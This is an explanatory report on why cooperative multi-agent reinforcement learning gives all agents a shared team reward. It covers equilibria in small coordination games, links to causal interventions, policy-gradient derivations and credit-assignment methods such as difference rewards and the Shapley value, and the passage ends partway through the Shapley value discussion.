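# Shared team rewards in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and their link to the causal effect of steering one agent

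## What do team reward, shaping reward and causal effect mean?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings, acts on them and receives a reward, which is a number that rates what happened. It could be a warehouse robot, a player in a card game or a program that controls a traffic light. In cooperative settings, the agents work on one task, and designers usually give them all the same reward, based on how well the whole team does.

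*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) links the use of shared team rewards to a causal question. It asks how much more likely a team becomes to reach an outcome the designer wants when one agent is steered and its teammates are left to adapt. The paper measures that outcome by the team's total utility, which is the score for the task (task utility) plus a score for whatever else the designer wants (secondary utility). If steering has to change this total, the learning process needs information about it, so a reward computed for the whole team seems the obvious signal. How far that reasoning holds depends on what a few terms mean, and several of them are easy to confuse.

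### One reward for the whole team

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or a probability for each action, based on what the agent knows. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that run. Many authors also use a discount factor to make later rewards count for less.

The basic model of a team is the team-reward Markov game. Liu and colleagues take their definition from work by Michael Littman in 2001 and build it from six parts: a set of agents, a set of states, a set of joint actions (a joint action lists one action for every agent), a transition function T that produces the next state from the current state and the joint action, a single reward function R, and an episode length L. At each step t the agents see the state s_t and act at the same moment. Their actions together form a_t, every agent receives the same number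 R(s_t, a_t), and the environment moves on to the next state. "Markov" means that the current state and joint action are enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. The agents look for a joint policy, one policy per agent, that maximises

E[ R(s_0, a_0) + R(s_1, a_1) + … + R(s_L, a_L) ],

where E stands for the average over any chance in the policies and the transitions. The number R(s_t, a_t) is the team reward. The expected sum is the team objective, and it is the yardstick for the team as a whole.

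The team reward R depends on the state and every agent's actions, so an agent that does its own part well can still receive a low reward because a teammate did badly. But sharing a reward makes the goal clear. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that "optimal" has an unambiguous meaning only under a common reward, since agents with different rewards may disagree about which joint policy is best.

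Agents in real teams seldom see the whole state. The usual model for such teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes it as a team with one shared reward, in which each agent acts on its own history of observations. Partial observability makes the best joint policy far harder to find, because each agent has to act well alongside teammates who respond to things it has never seen.

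### The two-door game and its equilibria

Most of the difficulties appear in a very small game. Two robots, A and B, each choose the left or right door once, at the same time. The team reward is 10 if they choose the same door and 0 otherwise.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Garrido-Merchán treats the definition as a condition to check: hold everyone else's policy fixed, see whether the remaining agent could do better, and repeat for each agent in turn. Suppose both robots go left. If A alone switches, the reward drops from 10 to 0, and the same is true of B, so both-left is an equilibrium. Both-right is an equilibrium for the same reason. These are the only two in which the robots do not randomise. (There is also a third, in which each robot tosses a fair coin and the pair earns 5 on average, but nobody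 would aim for it.)

The task score doesn't favour either door, but suppose the designer prefers the right one, perhaps because the left corridor needs to stay clear for people. This fits the formal set-up of Liu and colleagues, who want to reach one preferred equilibrium among several that all attain the same, maximal task utility. Their worked example differs from that set-up. Two logistics companies share a warehouse, and each can organise for space or for speed. If both choose space, they get 9 each. If both choose speed, they get 5 each. If they choose differently, one gets 3 and the other 6. This game also has two equilibria, but one is better for both companies, and the companies do not share a single reward. The two-door game has neither complication, so any pull towards the right-hand door has to come from the designer.

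### Rewards for one agent

An individual reward is one that can differ between agents on the same team. A shaping reward is an extra reward that the designer adds during training to guide learning, and it doesn't count toward the task score. The two are often combined. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a typical example. The agents earn the team reward only when all of them have finished their assigned tasks, which rarely happens early in training, so each agent also gets a positive reward for finishing its own task. This extra reward gives each agent feedback on its own progress long before the whole team succeeds.

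In this report, a bonus is a shaping reward given to only one agent. In the two-door game, the designer may give A, but not B, a positive bonus w for choosing right.

| A's door | B's door | Team reward (no bonus) | A receives, with bonus | B receives, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Left | 0 | w | 0 |
| Right | Right | 10 | 10 + w | 10 |

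As the third row shows, the bonus means A can receive a reward when the team receives nothing, which could not happen when both robots received the same number. Liu and colleagues divide rewards the same way. Every agent receives the task utility, and only the agent they steer also receives the secondary utility. In the two-door game, the task utility is the 10 or 0, the secondary utility is w, and the total utility is their sum.

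### Learning alone and learning together

An equilibrium is a point where agents can settle, but its definition does not explain how they get there. In independent learning, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán shows that this treatment is exact while the teammates' policies stay fixed, because the learner then faces a single-agent problem whose solution is its best reply to those policies. During training, however, the teammates are also learning, so the problem changes while the agent is solving it, and the usual guarantee that the algorithm will converge to a solution no longer applies.

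Agents that share a reward can still settle on a poor equilibrium, and which equilibrium they reach depends on how they learn. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents each pick action 0, 1 or 2 and always receive the same payoff. They get 10 if both pick 0, 6 if both pick 1 and 4 if both pick 2. If one picks 0 and the other picks 1, they lose 20, and every other mismatch gives 0. All three matching pairs are equilibria. Early in training, each agent's partner is still trying actions at random, and against a random partner action 0 averages −3.33, action 1 averages −4.67 and action 2 averages 1.33. Two independent learners that bootstrap from these estimates end up with 4, the worst of the three equilibria, although a central controller would find the 10 immediately.

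The common alternative is centralised training for decentralised execution, in which agents learn with access to joint information and then act on their own observations. Amato notes that nobody has defined centralised training formally, and treats information as centralised if it helps in training but would be unavailable at execution. Examples are the other agents' policies, the true state of the environment and a joint estimate of how well the team is doing. Such training requires a separate training phase, for instance in a simulator. Agents that have to learn while carrying out the task, without prior coordination, must use independent learning.

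### Setting a variable and observing it

Steering an agent is an intervention, and the result of an intervention can differ sharply from what past observations suggest. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the example of a seller who wonders what will happen if the price doubles. The seller can't tell from sales records alone, because customers may react differently from how they reacted when prices rose before. Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y given that we observe x, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when we set x ourselves. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the do-operator as replacing the rule that normally produces the variable with the constant x, while leaving every other rule in the model unchanged. The variable is then no longer affected by whatever used to affect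 it.

Suppose we add a lamp to the two-door game. It lights the left or right door with equal chance, and both robots can see it and have learned to go to the lit door. An observer will see B go right whenever A does, so P(B right | A right) = 1. If we instead override A and send it right whatever the lamp shows, B still follows the lamp, so P(B right | do(A right)) = 0.5, and the average team reward falls from 10 to 5. The lamp caused the match that the observer saw, and A's choice had no effect on B. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains the same example in general form. When a common cause fully determines two variables, observing that one is 1 makes the other certain to be 1, but setting one to 1 leaves the other's probability of being 1 at its original value, p.

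The fall to 5 assumes that B carries on as before. If B settles on its policy only after A's has changed, and can learn that A always goes right, then B's best choice is also to go right, and the pair earns 10 every time. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on its timing as well as its content. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out a framework for causal questions about agents who adapt to one another. It distinguishes pre-policy interventions, which happen before the agents select their policies, from post-policy interventions, which happen after. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to agents who each know about only some of the interventions. Liu and colleagues use pre-policy interventions, which they call pre-strategy interventions. They change how one agent, the targeted agent, decides, and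 the others can respond to the change. One possible way to do this is to offer A a bonus for going right, which changes what A gains from that choice but leaves A free to choose.

### Contribution, influence and the effect of steering

An agent's contribution is the effect of its action on the team reward. If B goes right whatever A does, A raises the team reward from 0 to 10 by going right instead of left.

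An agent's influence is the effect of its action on what its teammates do or on the states they reach, whether or not the team gains from it. If the game is changed so that B sees A's choice before moving, A has as much influence over a B that always copies A as over a B that always takes the other door. But the team earns 10 every time in the first case and 0 in the second.

An agent's contribution is hard to separate from its influence on other agents because part of an action's effect on the outcome may pass through what those agents do. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, illustrate this with an AI system that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the AI suggested treatment C, the patient did badly, and an analyst calculates that treatment E would probably have led to a better result. E may suit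 the patient better, or it may look better only because suggesting it would have prompted the clinician to step in differently. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore define a separate measure for the part of an action's effect on the outcome that passes through chosen other agents. That part was often large in their simulations, one of which used a sepsis environment. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) extends this by relating an action's total effect to one part that passes through agents' later actions and another that passes through the states of the environment.

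The causal effect of steering an agent is the resulting change in the probability of a desired team outcome. Suppose the designer wants both robots to go right, but without steering, half of all training runs end with both going right and half with both going left. If steering A to the right before B has settled makes every run end with both going right, the probability of the desired outcome rises from 0.5 to 1. The team reward is 10 in every run, with or without steering, so a designer who recorded only the task score would not detect the effect.

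## Why do cooperative agents usually get the same reward?

The shared reward comes from the economics of organisations. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) wanted to analyse organisations with the new mathematics of games, statistical decisions and communication. He thought the whole task too big to do at once, so he began with a particularly simple kind of organisation, the team. Radner (2018), who developed the theory with him, defines a team in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs, but control different decisions and may act on different information. For example, two branch managers would be a team if they both wanted the highest total profit but each knew only their local customers.

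It is a strong assumption that people working together have the same interests. Groves, an economist who studied employees whose aims differ from their employer's, observed that standard team problems involve no conflict of interest and therefore no incentive problem. The designer of trained agents writes their reward, and can make the assumption true by giving every agent the same one.

Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted the idea in the 1990s. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) proposed a general model of agents who act over many steps and share one utility function. Later researchers also drew on *Value-function reinforcement learning in Markov games* (Littman, 2001) when they modelled the environment as a Markov game. By the time deep learning reached the field, the shared reward had become part of the problem's definition.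 *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes cooperative learning as several agents jointly optimising a single team reward, which is the only reward each agent receives.

Their method, VDN, learns a score for each agent's actions and trains the sum of the scores to predict the team's return. Three other standard algorithms also train on one shared reward. QMIX combines the scores more flexibly than a sum, but the best joint action still consists of each agent's own best action. COMA compares the value of an agent's action with the average value of the actions it could have taken, holding its teammates' actions fixed. MAPPO learns to estimate the team's future return from the state of the environment and uses that one estimate to improve every agent's policy. Agents in VDN and QMIX have separate scores but share one reward,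 and *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a single agent's score does not by itself estimate any expected return.

Benchmarks adopted shared rewards too. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, all of which gave every agent the same reward. Two of the tasks were originally competitive, and the researchers made them cooperative by having a pretrained policy control the opposing side. According to *MARLlib* (2022), every algorithm in the widely used PyMARL code was built for one set of StarCraft battles, in which agents learn to cooperate for a higher team reward. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) covers eleven algorithms, including QMIX, COMA and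 MAPPO, and also uses only fully cooperative tasks.

Researchers still give cooperative agents the same reward partly out of habit, because comparing a new method with old results requires tasks and code that supply a single shared reward. There are also mathematical reasons for doing so.

### The best joint policy is an equilibrium

*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives one explanation for the shared reward. A Nash equilibrium concerns what each agent can gain for itself and does not encourage cooperation. Designers who use it as their definition of a stable solution therefore have to give every agent the same reward to force them to cooperate.

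Sharing works in the sense that no agent has a reason to leave the team's best joint policy. To prove this, let J(π) be the team objective under joint policy π, and let π* be a joint policy that maximises it. Suppose agent i alone switches to some other policy π′ᵢ while its teammates keep theirs, which we write as π*₋ᵢ. The result is still a joint policy, and π* is the best of those, so

J(π′ᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ J(π*).

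Under a shared reward, J is also agent i's own expected return, so agent i has gained nothing by switching. The same holds for every other agent, so π* is a Nash equilibrium. The proof holds for any number of agents, however much they can see. It requires π* to be the best of the joint policies available to the team, including those that one agent can reach by changing only its own policy.

Agents trained on individual rewards can fail to maximize the team's total reward. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (Freed, Kapoor et al., 2021) describes a task with two groups of agents and a goal region for each group. An agent earns a reward for approaching either goal and for being inside it, and earlier rewards count for more. But if it enters the other group's goal, every member of that group receives a penalty. Total reward is highest when all agents go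 to their own group's goal, but each agent earns most by going to the nearest goal, which is the wrong one about half the time. Agents trained on their own rewards learned a severely suboptimal strategy.

A shared reward removes this kind of conflict, but it doesn't ensure coordination. The robots in the two-door game have the same reward, yet they get no reward if A goes left and B goes right.

### Each agent's gradient is part of the team's gradient

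A second reason is that a shared reward suits many learning algorithms. These algorithms estimate the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to a policy's parameters raises the expected return fastest, and take a small step in that direction. When agents share a reward but have separate parameters, their individual steps combine into one that improves the team objective.

Let θᵢ be the parameters of agent i's policy πᵢ, and θ the parameters of all the agents together. Write τ for one complete run of the task, and hₜⁱ for what agent i has observed by step t. The probability of the run is a product of three kinds of factor:

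P(τ) = P(s₀) × ∏ₜ ∏ᵢ πᵢ(aₜⁱ | hₜⁱ; θᵢ) × ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

These are the chance of the starting state, the chance that each agent picks the action it did, and the chance that the environment responds as it did. (If the observations are noisy, they add a fourth factor, which doesn't depend on θ either.) Let G(τ) be the sum of the team rewards in the run, so that J(θ) is the sum of P(τ)G(τ) over all possible runs. To differentiate it, we use the fact that the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only agent i's own terms in that sum contain θᵢ. This gives

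∇J with respect to θᵢ = E[ G(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log πᵢ(aₜⁱ | hₜⁱ; θᵢ) ].

Agent i can estimate the right-hand side from its own observations and actions and the team reward, without knowing its teammates' policies. The left-hand side is the θᵢ component of the gradient of the team objective J. If all agents update at once with the same step size, the team takes on average the same step as a central learner that adjusts all the separate policies to increase J.

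Individual rewards break this match. Suppose the team objective is the sum of the agents' separate returns, J = J¹ + … + Jⁿ. The gradient for θᵢ is then a sum with one term for each agent's return. Le and Ta (2026) point out in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* that an agent trained only on its own reward keeps only the term for its own return, so it ignores how its actions affect its teammates' rewards.

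In the two-door game, let A go right with probability p and B with probability q. The team objective is 10[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)], and its slope in p is 20q − 10, so A becomes more likely to go right whenever B goes right more than half the time. If A also gets a bonus w for going right, A's slope becomes 20q − 10 + w, so A shifts towards the right door when q exceeds 0.5 − w/20. When q is between that value and 0.5, A's update lowers the team objective, at least for the moment.

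The match between the gradients has limits even when agents share a reward. Papoudakis and colleagues note that agents often share one network. The agents' terms then add up to the gradient for the shared parameters, and no agent has its own part of that gradient. The derivation also doesn't cover Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions and doesn't follow this gradient. A more serious limit is that the match holds only on average. In a single run, G(τ) includes the effects of every agent's actions and luck, so each agent's gradient estimate gets noisier as the team grows. A gradient also describes only small changes, so a team that follows it can stop at a joint policy far worse than the best one.

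### Training on the score, and splitting it

A shared reward also trains each agent to raise the same number by which researchers later judge the team. Papoudakis and colleagues, for example, rank algorithms by average return over five training runs. A designer who instead trains agents on individual rewards must show that agents who maximise those rewards also do well for the team. This is hard to show. Sunehag and colleagues observe that shaping a reward is difficult even for a single agent, and that only a small class of shaped rewards is sure to leave the best policy unchanged.

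The advantage depends on what the score captures. Averaging scores over training runs can hide which equilibrium each run reached. If half the runs of a game end at 11 and the other half at 7, the mean is 9, which no run produced. The score also doesn't show anything it wasn't built to measure, such as which door the two robots chose. Liu and colleagues start from this limitation, noting that maximising a single team reward may not reliably produce the additional properties a designer wants.

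Wang and colleagues show that an agent should act the same way whether it receives the whole team reward or an equal share of it. With n agents, an equal share is J/n, and any policy that maximises J also maximises J/n. In the two-door game, each robot would receive 5 for a match instead of 10. For a plain gradient method, splitting the reward has the same effect as dividing the step size by n.

Two conditions apply in practice. The number of agents has to stay fixed. If robots drop out during an episode and the remaining ones split each reward, each robot gets a larger share of later rewards, which may change which policy is best. The designer also has to rescale any additional reward. If robot A gets a bonus of 1 for going right, the bonus is a tenth of its reward for a match when both robots receive the full 10, but a fifth when they split it and receive 5 each.

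### An equilibrium can fall short of the optimum

Under a shared reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but there can also be worse equilibria. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) demonstrates this with the climbing game. Agents A and B each choose one of three actions, and both receive the number in the table.

| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 |
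|---|---|---|---|
| B plays b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, at (a0, b0). It is an equilibrium, since either agent would lower the payoff by switching alone. Another equilibrium is (a1, b1), with a payoff of 7. If A switches alone from there, the payoff drops to −30 or 6, and if B switches alone, it drops to −30 or 0. The agents can get from 7 to 11 only by switching at the same time.

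As in Garrido-Merchán's example, each agent first comes to favour the action that does best against a random partner. For A this is a2, which averages 3.67, while a0 averages −6.33 and a1 averages −7.67. For B it is b2, which averages 1.67, while b0 averages −6.33 and b1 averages −5.67. The pair starts at (a2, b2), which gives a reward of 5 and is not an equilibrium. As B keeps exploring, it finds that b1 gives 6 against a2 and switches. A then switches to a1, which gives 7 against b1. Claus and Boutilier observed this path in their experiments, and the learners stayed at (a1, b1) once they reached it.

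A has a strong incentive to avoid a0. Suppose B plays only b0 or b1. Then a0 is A's best choice only if B plays b0 more than about 77% of the time. Below that, the safer a2 has a higher average reward because its reward is never below 0.

Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that see each other's actions and learn a value for every pair of actions. These agents can learn that (a0, b0) gives a reward of 11, but they still choose the best reply to what their partner has been doing, so they performed much like independent learners. Claus and Boutilier argued that, if exploration fades slowly enough, both kinds of learner almost surely converge to an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

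Changing how the agents explore did help. In a related game with two equally good optima, agents that judged an action partly by the highest reward it could bring and partly by what they expected of their partner reached an optimum every time. Agents that looked only at the highest possible reward did poorly because they had no way to agree on which optimum to aim for. A later paper, *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, presents an algorithm for independent learners that see the global state but not each other's actions, and proves that it converges to the team optimum. A team with a shared reward can therefore do better than 7, depending on the learning algorithm.

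Team theorists call a set of decision rules person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the team's result by changing only their own rule. When all members have the same reward, this is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Such a set of rules may not be the best one overall. In 1962, Radner proved that a team has only one person-by-person optimal solution, and that it is the best overall, if each member decides once, nobody's decision affects what the others observe, and the team's loss is a smooth, strictly convex function of the decisions.

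The reason is easiest to see using payoff, which is the cost with its sign reversed. A smooth, strictly concave payoff has a single peak. If no member can gain by making a small change alone, the slope is zero in every member's direction. Because the payoff is smooth, the slope is then also zero in every combined direction, and because the payoff is concave, this flat point is the peak.

A team can get stuck below its best reward if the reward function isn't smooth, even if it is strictly concave. For example, two robots lift the ends of a beam to heights x and y, and the team's reward is the height of the lower end minus an effort penalty of (x² + y²)/4. At x = y = 0.5, the reward is 0.375. If one robot lifts its end higher, the penalty grows but the lower end doesn't rise, and if it lowers its end, the height falls by more than the penalty does. Neither robot can increase the reward alone,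 yet the team would get 0.5 at x = y = 1. They are stuck because the reward function has a crease where the two heights are equal.

Reinforcement learning rarely meets Radner's conditions, because agents usually act many times and their actions change what their teammates see. Even the one-shot two-door game fails them, because its payoff is not concave in p and q. The payoff peaks where both agents choose left and where both choose right, and the coin-tossing equilibrium is a saddle point between those peaks.

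### Starting from individual rewards

Freed and colleagues argue that individual rewards are a more general starting point than a shared reward. A shared reward is the special case in which all the individual rewards are equal, and many sets of individual rewards, especially in tasks with some competition, can't be written as one shared reward. They also argue that real tasks often supply individual rewards. For example, a delivery vehicle has its own rate of deliveries, and in football we know who scored.

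Freed and colleagues still want each agent to maximise the team objective, the sum of everyone's rewards. But they object to adding up the rewards before the agents learn from them, because the total doesn't show which agent each reward came from.

Freed and colleagues give the example of a car factory where robot 1 puts wheels on a conveyor belt, robot 2 puts car bodies on it, and robot 3 assembles them. As long as robots 1 and 2 stay out of each other's way, robot 1's actions don't affect robot 2's reward, so including that reward only adds noise to robot 1's gradient. Robot 3's reward does depend on robot 1, so it has to stay in robot 1's update. Their method, partial reward decoupling, estimates which agents' rewards an agent can affect and drops the rest from that agent's update. If the estimate is right, this changes the noise in the gradient, but the average is still the team's gradient.

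They compared decoupling with training agents on the sum of all rewards and with training each agent only on its own. In one task, each of 30 agents was rewarded for its partner's progress towards a goal. Agents trained only on their own rewards made almost no progress, since their actions didn't affect those rewards. Agents trained with decoupling learned faster than those trained on the summed reward and reached a higher score. Late in training, their gradient estimates were also less noisy, with less than a tenth of the variance. In two of the collision-avoidance tasks, the penalty went to agents that had not collided. Decoupling only slightly outperformed the summed reward when all the bystanders were penalised, but its lead was much larger when only bystanders in the same team of eight were. This is what one would expect if the gain comes from removing irrelevant rewards.

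Le and Ta also account for timing. They draw a graph of which agents can affect which others at each step, and count a teammate's reward in an agent's update only from the step when the agent's action could have affected that teammate. The result is close to learning from one's own reward if the agents hardly interact, and is the ordinary team gradient if they all affect one another immediately.

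They tested the method on a foraging benchmark in which agents must sometimes combine their strength to collect food. They altered the benchmark to keep each agent's reward separate. IPPO is an independent learning algorithm, and MAPPO is its counterpart with centralised training. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results.

| Algorithm | Own reward only | Summed reward | Dependence graph |
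|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

For both algorithms, training on the summed reward worked better than training each agent on its own reward, but keeping the rewards separate and combining them selectively worked better than either. This is good evidence that the usual sum wastes information in tasks where agents interact only occasionally. However, the method brought no improvement on a lightweight version of the StarCraft benchmark. Le and Ta's procedure infers the graph from what each agent can see locally and from its teammates' actions, and they warn that it may fail where the effects depend on more than that.

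Both methods also need individual rewards to start from. In the two-door game, the reward of 10 depends on both choices together, so no measurement could divide it into, say, 4 from A and 6 from B. When a task yields only a joint result, each agent has to work out its own part from the team reward.

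## How can one agent find its own part in a shared reward?

Credit assignment, the task of working out each agent's part in a team reward, is largely a statistical problem. Teammates' actions also change the reward, so an agent has to separate its own effect from theirs.

### Noise from teammates

Suppose N agents each act once per trial. Every agent has a good action that adds 1 to the team reward and a bad action that subtracts 1. The agents haven't yet learned which is which, so they all choose at random. Agent A tries each of its two actions m times and compares the average team rewards.

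The expected difference between the two averages is 2. Each of the other N − 1 agents adds +1 or −1 with equal chance, which has a variance of 1, so the team reward varies around its mean with variance N − 1 whichever action A takes. An average over m trials has variance (N − 1)/m, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2(N − 1)/m. The standard error is the square root of this. A can tell its actions apart at two standard errors when

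2 = 2√(2(N − 1)/m), which gives m = 2(N − 1).

A needs 18 trials of each action in a team of 10 and 198 in a team of 100. If A received only its own +1 or −1, one trial of each would be enough.

All the agents can learn from the same trials, so the total number of trials doesn't grow by another factor of N. But at two standard errors, each agent still has about a 2.3% chance of ranking its actions wrongly, so in a team of 100 about two agents will rank theirs wrongly. The noise also shrinks as teammates' choices become more consistent. A teammate that picks its good action 90% of the time adds a variance of 0.36 instead of 1, and one that has stopped exploring adds none. The noise is therefore worst early in training, which is also when the agents in the climbing game start moving toward a poor equilibrium.

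*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) describes this as a signal-to-noise problem and compares it to paying employees in stock options. Options give everyone a reason to help the company, but they usually work better in small companies than in large ones, where employees can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

### How the number of trials grows with the team

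Averaging is a crude way to learn. A cleverer algorithm could try combinations of actions chosen to be informative, but it would still need more trials as the team grew. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) proves this for a game with n agents, each of which has a right action that earns 1 and a wrong action that earns 0. The team reward is the average of these individual rewards. For any algorithm that learns only from the team reward, there is some assignment of right and wrong actions for which it needs at least

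(0.32n + ln ¼) / ln(n + 1)

trials to come within 0.05 of the best score, which is 1.

The proof works by counting. The team reward can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different records. A learner that doesn't randomise turns each record into one final policy, so it has at most that many possible final policies. If a coin toss decides which action is right for each agent, the chance that any given policy is nearly correct shrinks exponentially with n. Unless m grows almost in proportion to n, the learner has too few possible final policies to do well on every assignment of right actions.

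Bagnell and Ng give the example of 100,000 traffic lights that get one trial a day, and suggest that learning could take on the order of 100,000 days. Their formula gives a minimum of only about 2,800 days, or more than seven years, because it has a logarithm in the denominator. For 100 agents the minimum is 7 trials, far below the 198 per action that simple averaging needs. These minimums apply even to the best possible algorithm, and ordinary learners may need many more trials.

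With individual rewards, the number of trials needed can grow as slowly as log n, where n is the number of agents. Bagnell and Ng assume that each agent directly affects only a limited number of neighbours, that the learner knows who those neighbours are, and that exploration reaches every local situation often enough. The learner then uses each agent's data to estimate a small local model, so all n models improve during the same trials. The log n appears because estimating more models makes it more likely that at least one is badly wrong, and each model needs a little more data to offset this. The learner still has to solve the combined model afterwards, which can take a lot of computation.

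They also tested a plain policy gradient method on a network of computers in which the agents decide which machines to reboot, and a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed. With the team reward, the number of trials needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. With local rewards, it stayed about the same, even with more than 100 agents. However, the local learners were not guaranteed to find the best joint policy, because each ignored its effect on agents outside its neighbourhood.

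Le and Ta derive a similar result for policy gradients. They calculate how many samples are enough for the agents to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero. Using their dependence graph instead of the full summed reward lowers that number by a factor of up to N, with a larger reduction when the agents affect one another less.

### Lazy agents

A shared reward can also discourage an agent from learning even when there is little noise. Sunehag and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem and illustrate it with a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals. Once one player has become the better scorer, the team does worse on average when the other player shoots. The weaker player therefore learns to avoid shooting and gets no chance to improve.

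The team reward is accurate in this example, since the weaker player's shots do lower the score at that stage. But the team loses the improvement that would have come from practice. A more precise estimate of each player's current contribution would only confirm that the weaker player should stop shooting.

Sunehag and colleagues saw the problem in pairs of agents with small neural networks (32 units per layer). The agents moved around grid-world mazes and could see only a few squares ahead. When one central learner controlled both agents, it often found inefficient policies in which one agent worked and the other did little. VDN, which gives each agent its own score and trains the sum, did much better overall but had the same problem in a task called Fetch. In Fetch, the agents collect objects from the far side of a map and bring them back, and the team earns 3 points for a pick-up and 5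 for a delivery. VDN agents with separate networks became lazy when only one narrow corridor connected the two sides.

Agents that shared one network and knew their roles learned the same task perfectly. With a shared network, each agent can use whatever the other learns, so neither can fall far behind. But sharing a network caused problems in a game where one player earned ten times as many points as the other for the same fruit. All of these games had two players, so the results show that lazy agents can arise, but not how common they are in larger teams.

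VDN also partly solved the credit assignment problem. In Fetch, each agent's score mostly rose just before that agent's own pick-ups and deliveries, even though both agents received every reward. The network learned this division from the team reward alone. Other methods calculate an agent's contribution explicitly.

### The difference reward

The most direct method is to ask what the team would have received if one agent had acted differently. Wolpert and Tumer define a payoff for agent i that later authors call the difference reward:

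Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, a₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

Here s is the state, a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ contains the teammates' actions, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i. The default is often to do nothing, in which case Dᵢ is the amount the team would have lost without agent i. Wolpert and Tumer named this payoff the Wonderful Life Utility, after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees how his town would have fared without him.

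In the game where each agent adds +1 or −1, the teammates' contributions appear in both terms of A's difference reward and cancel. If the default action adds nothing, A's difference reward is its own +1 or −1. In a team of 100, A then needs one trial of each action instead of 198. The cancellation is complete only because the shared reward is the sum of the agents' contributions. When the value of A's action depends on what teammates do, as in the two-door game, their choices still affect A's difference reward.

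For a single decision, the difference reward never changes how an agent ranks its own actions. Let x and y be two actions open to agent i, and hold the state and the teammates' actions fixed. The subtracted term is the same for both, so

Dᵢ(x) − Dᵢ(y) = R(s, a₋ᵢ, x) − R(s, a₋ᵢ, y).

If action x gives the agent 3 more reward than action y, it also gives the team 3 more. This holds for any default action that doesn't depend on what the agent chose.

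The game therefore also keeps all its Nash equilibria, including the bad ones. In the climbing game, suppose B plays b1 and A's default is a2, which gives the team 6. A's difference reward is 1 for a1, 0 for a2 and −36 for a0, so A stays with a1 and the team's reward stays at 7.

Wolpert and Tumer report large gains over the team reward in a game where each player chooses which night of the week to visit a bar. An evening is dull if too few people come and unpleasant if too many do, and the aim is to maximise total enjoyment. In their earlier work on this game, difference rewards had improved performance by orders of magnitude. They had also tested difference rewards on computer networks, where routers that send each packet by its own quickest route can create bottlenecks for everyone else. Routers trained on difference rewards moved substantially more traffic.

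The main practical difficulty is that R(s, a₋ᵢ, cᵢ) is the reward for a joint action the team didn't take. The designer has to know the reward function, or have a simulator that can return to the same state and try the default action. The default can also be hard to choose. Standing still may be harmless for a warehouse robot but not for a car on a motorway.

Wolpert and Tumer's other payoff, the Aristocrat Utility, doesn't require choosing a default. It is the team reward minus the average team reward over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. Under mild approximations, this gives the clearest signal of any payoff that subtracts a term independent of the agent's action. But the average depends on the agent's policy, which changes once the agent starts learning from the new payoff. To avoid this circularity, Wolpert and Tumer suggest using a fixed default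 close to the agent's average action.

### Sharing out a joint result

Difference rewards needn't add up to the team reward. Suppose the team gets a reward of 10 if at least two agents lift a box. If three agents lift it, the team would still succeed without any one of them, so each difference reward is 10 − 10 = 0, and the total is 0. If only two lift it, the team would fail without either of them, so each difference reward is 10 − 0 = 10, and the total is 20.

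The zeros correctly measure how the team's reward would change if one lifter stopped, though they may look unfair. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is instead a way to divide a group's shared reward among its members. Suppose the agents join the group one at a time, in random order, and each gets credit for whatever its arrival adds to the group's reward. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

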